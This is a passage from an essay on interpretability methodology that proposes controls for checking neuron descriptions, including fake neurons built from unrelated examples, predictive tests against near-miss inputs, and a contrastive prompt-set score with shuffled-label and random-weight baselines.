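Researchers could make fake neurons by combining the examples of two real neurons whose descriptions are unrelated, such as poetry and dice, and matching the activation strengths to those of a typical neuron. They would then give human or AI investigators a mix of fake and real neurons without saying which is which. If superposition holds, a network should combine things that rarely occur together, so the fakes should include such pairs.

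Suppose the investigators find one main job in 90% of real poles and never miss one that is there. If they also find one in 80% of the fakes, the 90% could arise even if only half of the real poles have one, because all of that half would pass and so would 80% of the rest. If they find one in only 10% of the fakes, about 89% of the real poles must have one. The same audit result can therefore mean very different things, and this control takes little extra work for anyone who already has AI agents doing the audit.

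A description should also predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. Investigators can write the description down first, then test it on inputs from the whole range of the neuron's activity, including near misses. A description that is too broad, such as "made in Italy", will fail because it also predicts responses to espresso machines and Venetian glass. The baseline is the plain list that the description replaces. If "V-shape" predicts the neuron's activity no better than "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts", it is at best a tidier restatement of the list.

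One example in the essay comes close to such a test. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Once decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali was also connected to "pr". This is impressive because the connection wasn't visible in the text itself. Still, it would help to also decode addresses that don't activate the neuron, as a control. If "pr" makes up 0.5% of letter pairs, a decoded address with 60 pairs has about a 26% chance of containing it by coincidence.

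Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, has built controls of this sort into a method for reading neurons directly. It starts from a known concept and asks which neurons respond to it. For the "for" loop in the programming language Python, the method generates three sets of prompts: A contains real loops, B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, and C is ordinary code. Each neuron's score is

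(average activation on A − average activation on B) / spread of its activation on C

If a neuron averages 4.5 on real loops and 3.5 on the word "for" elsewhere, and its ordinary spread is 0.5, it scores 2. Without set B, a neuron that responds to any use of "for" would look like a loop detector.

Wilam then shuffles the labels of A and B, and separately compares two halves of the same set. The scores can be interpreted only if the real comparison gives a clearly stronger result than both of these nulls. Drawing a second sample of prompts shows how much the scores vary by chance, and testing the same architecture with random weights shows how much of the result appears without training.

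The same design would suit the cat-and-car neuron. Set A would hold V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars, set B would hold cats and cars without the V, and set C would hold ordinary photos. A high score would favour the V-shape explanation, and a score near or below zero would favour something closer to the old description. The method measures only the concepts a researcher chooses to test, so it would not reveal any further meaning.
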